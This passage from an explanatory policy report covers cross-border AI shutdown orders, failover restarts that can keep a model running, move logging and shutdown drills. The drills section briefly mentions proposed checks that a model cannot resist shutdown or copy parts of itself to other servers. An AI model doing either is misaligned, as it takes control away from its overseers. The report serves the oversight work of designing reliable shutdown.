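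China also requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies with large amounts of personal data to store that data in the country, and to pass a government assessment before sending it abroad.

Weights usually fall outside these rules, although European regulators say a model may contain personal data if people can extract that data from it. An operator may therefore be allowed to start an instance in a country where it can't send its users' sessions. It has to give the scheduler a list of permitted countries for each customer. The list has to apply to failover too, so a session has to wait if the only healthy host is in a country that isn't on the list.

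| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it would record | Would a runtime move trigger a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Expected in the defence bill | Location or inventory of exported chips | No |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Customers and their owners, some chip shipments | Not by itself, though linking sites may require a licence |
| Cloud identity proposal of 2024 | Apparently never final | Foreign customers, some training runs | No |
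| GDPR | In force | Categories of data and the countries they go to | No, but the move may be illegal |

### One order and three countries

Suppose an American company runs a general-purpose model for customers around the world. One instance has two shards in Frankfurt and two in London. A second instance runs entirely in Virginia, and a scheduler moves sessions between the two instances. The European Commission, acting for the whole EU, tells the company to withdraw the model.

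The order goes to the company as the model's provider. A provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it, who can receive the order and supply documents but probably has no access to the machines. Article 93 gives the Commission no power to send the same order to the cloud companies.

| Party | What it can do | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Stop both instances in all three countries | Copies it doesn't control |
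| The cloud company in Frankfurt | Switch off two hosts | The other hosts keep running |
| German authorities | Seize or disconnect the Frankfurt hosts, if German law gives them grounds | No power in London or Virginia |
| British and American authorities | Act under their own laws | No general duty to carry out an EU order |

An order under Article 93 applies to the EU market, not to the machines in the EU. To comply, the company has to stop serving European customers, including those whose sessions run in Virginia, but it could leave the shards in Frankfurt running for customers in Brazil. If the model were attacking other computers and the Commission wanted it stopped everywhere, a market withdrawal would not be enough. The Commission would need the company's cooperation or help from the other two governments.

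Formal channels for getting help from other countries are poorly suited to shutting down a model. Germany, Britain and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has contact points that answer at any hour and lets one country ask another to preserve data quickly. These requests can secure logs before somebody deletes them, but they serve criminal investigations and don't oblige anyone to shut down a model. Requests for evidence through legal assistance treaties often take months. National AI safety institutes also work together, mainly on testing. The fastest channel is the company, whose staff can reach all the machines from one office.

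German authorities acting alone would have little effect. If they disconnected the two hosts in Frankfurt, the first instance would stop producing text. The company's recovery software could send the token lists of that instance's sessions to Virginia, where the answers would continue. The software could also load the two missing shards in London, which would take about half a minute if each were the size of the shard in the earlier example.

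This can happen without anyone intending it, since the scheduler would do the same after a power cut. Whether it breaches a shutdown order depends on the order's wording. If the order requires the company to switch off two named hosts, the company has obeyed it even though the model is still running. If it requires the company to stop serving European customers, the company is in breach for as long as it answers them, wherever their sessions run. If it requires the company to stop the whole deployment, every restart is a breach, whichever country it happens in. Companies know that orchestrators restart programs, so a company that left automatic recovery on after receiving such an order would have trouble calling the restart an accident.

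A regulator could avoid most of these problems by writing an order that names the model and its deployments instead of hosts. The order should also require the company to pause migration and automatic restarts before the shutdown, and to list every host used since the order arrived. It should cover sessions that fallback software might send to another model.

### A duty to log moves

The Commission could check such a list only if the company had kept records. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, from the same postponed dates as Article 14, but it doesn't specifically require the log to show which host did the work. A separate rule could require operators of the largest models to keep the joint record described earlier, which has an entry for every start and stop of a shard, and to add the country to each entry.

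Storing the log would be cheap. If an operator has 10,000 hosts, each changes its load five times a day, and an entry takes 1 KB, the log grows by 50 MB a day. Even 100 million session moves a day would add 100 GB a day, and a year of these entries would cost less than $1,000 a month to store at typical cloud prices. The main expense would be connecting the logs of different clouds, protecting them and paying people to check them. Some companies already record part of this information. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, can send a request to another region when one is busy, and it logs the region that handled the request.

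Secrecy, the objection raised earlier to a joint record, is a bigger problem than storage. But the company can keep the log itself and send the regulator only a daily fingerprint of it, so that any later change would be detectable. A dishonest company could still leave entries out from the start, so an auditor would have to compare the log with the cloud companies' bills.

The case for reporting session moves to a government is weak, for the privacy reasons given earlier. When an operator receives an order, it needs to be able to find one session, and it can do this with internal records that it deletes after a few weeks.

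### Shutdown drills

A company may wrongly believe it has stopped a model, as OpenAI did with its forgotten checkpoint in July. The California report proposes regular tests by independent experts, who would also check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

A useful drill could work as follows:

1. The auditor starts test sessions on the deployment and then orders a stop at a time the staff don't know in advance.
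2. The operator stops the deployment, and the auditor notes when each test session produces its last token.
3. The auditor watches for a day to see whether an orchestrator starts a replacement or a session resumes elsewhere.
4. The auditor compares the hosts that stopped with the cloud companies' records to find any the operator forgot.

Reliability is the main objection. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt work overnight and that using a switch too aggressively could cause economic harm. The disruption from planned drills can be small. A service with guaranteed availability of 99.9% may be down for 526 minutes a year, and four ten-minute drills would use 8% of that.

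An operator could hide a shutdown drill from customers by stopping one region at a time and moving its sessions to the others, but this would test whether the service survives the loss of a region, which is nearly the opposite of a shutdown. A better compromise is to run most drills on a separate deployment that uses the same software and serves only test traffic. The operator would still need to stop the real deployment on rare occasions, because drills on a copy can miss faults in the real system.

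Drills would also show customers whether they can work without the model. A hospital, for example, could find out before an emergency that it can't manage ten minutes without one. Banks in the EU already have to test their critical computer systems every year and plan for the loss of important suppliers. Barnett and colleagues want similar fail-safe mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, in case AI systems cause failures that spread.

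Another objection in the same article, from Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, is that AI is on phones, laptops and company networks, and somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. She is right about open-weight models, and no drill at the developer would help with those. Her objection is much weaker for a model whose weights have never left the company, and that is also where a drill is most informative.

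### Who may give the order

Whoever controls a tested shutdown system could also abuse it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticises lawmakers for leaving it dangerously unclear who decides on a shutdown, what is shut off and when this is justified. A government could stop a service because it produced criticism of officials, or threaten to stop it to win a concession. Under the California proposal, a shutdown order would stay in force while a court heard the company's appeal. This is reasonable, because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm during months of litigation. But if a government shut down a service the week before an election, winning in court the following spring would do little for the company.

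Some business leaders support a power to stop models despite these risks. The Leadership Now Project has called for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The danger of abuse is a reason to limit the government's power to order shutdowns, but it is less of a reason to avoid requiring companies to be ready for them. A company that can reliably stop its own model is safer even if no government ever orders it to. A law could make emergency orders take effect at once but, like a lease, expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renewed them. The government would have to publish its reasons afterwards. The operator should also keep the weights in secure storage so that it can restart the service if the judge refuses to renew the order.
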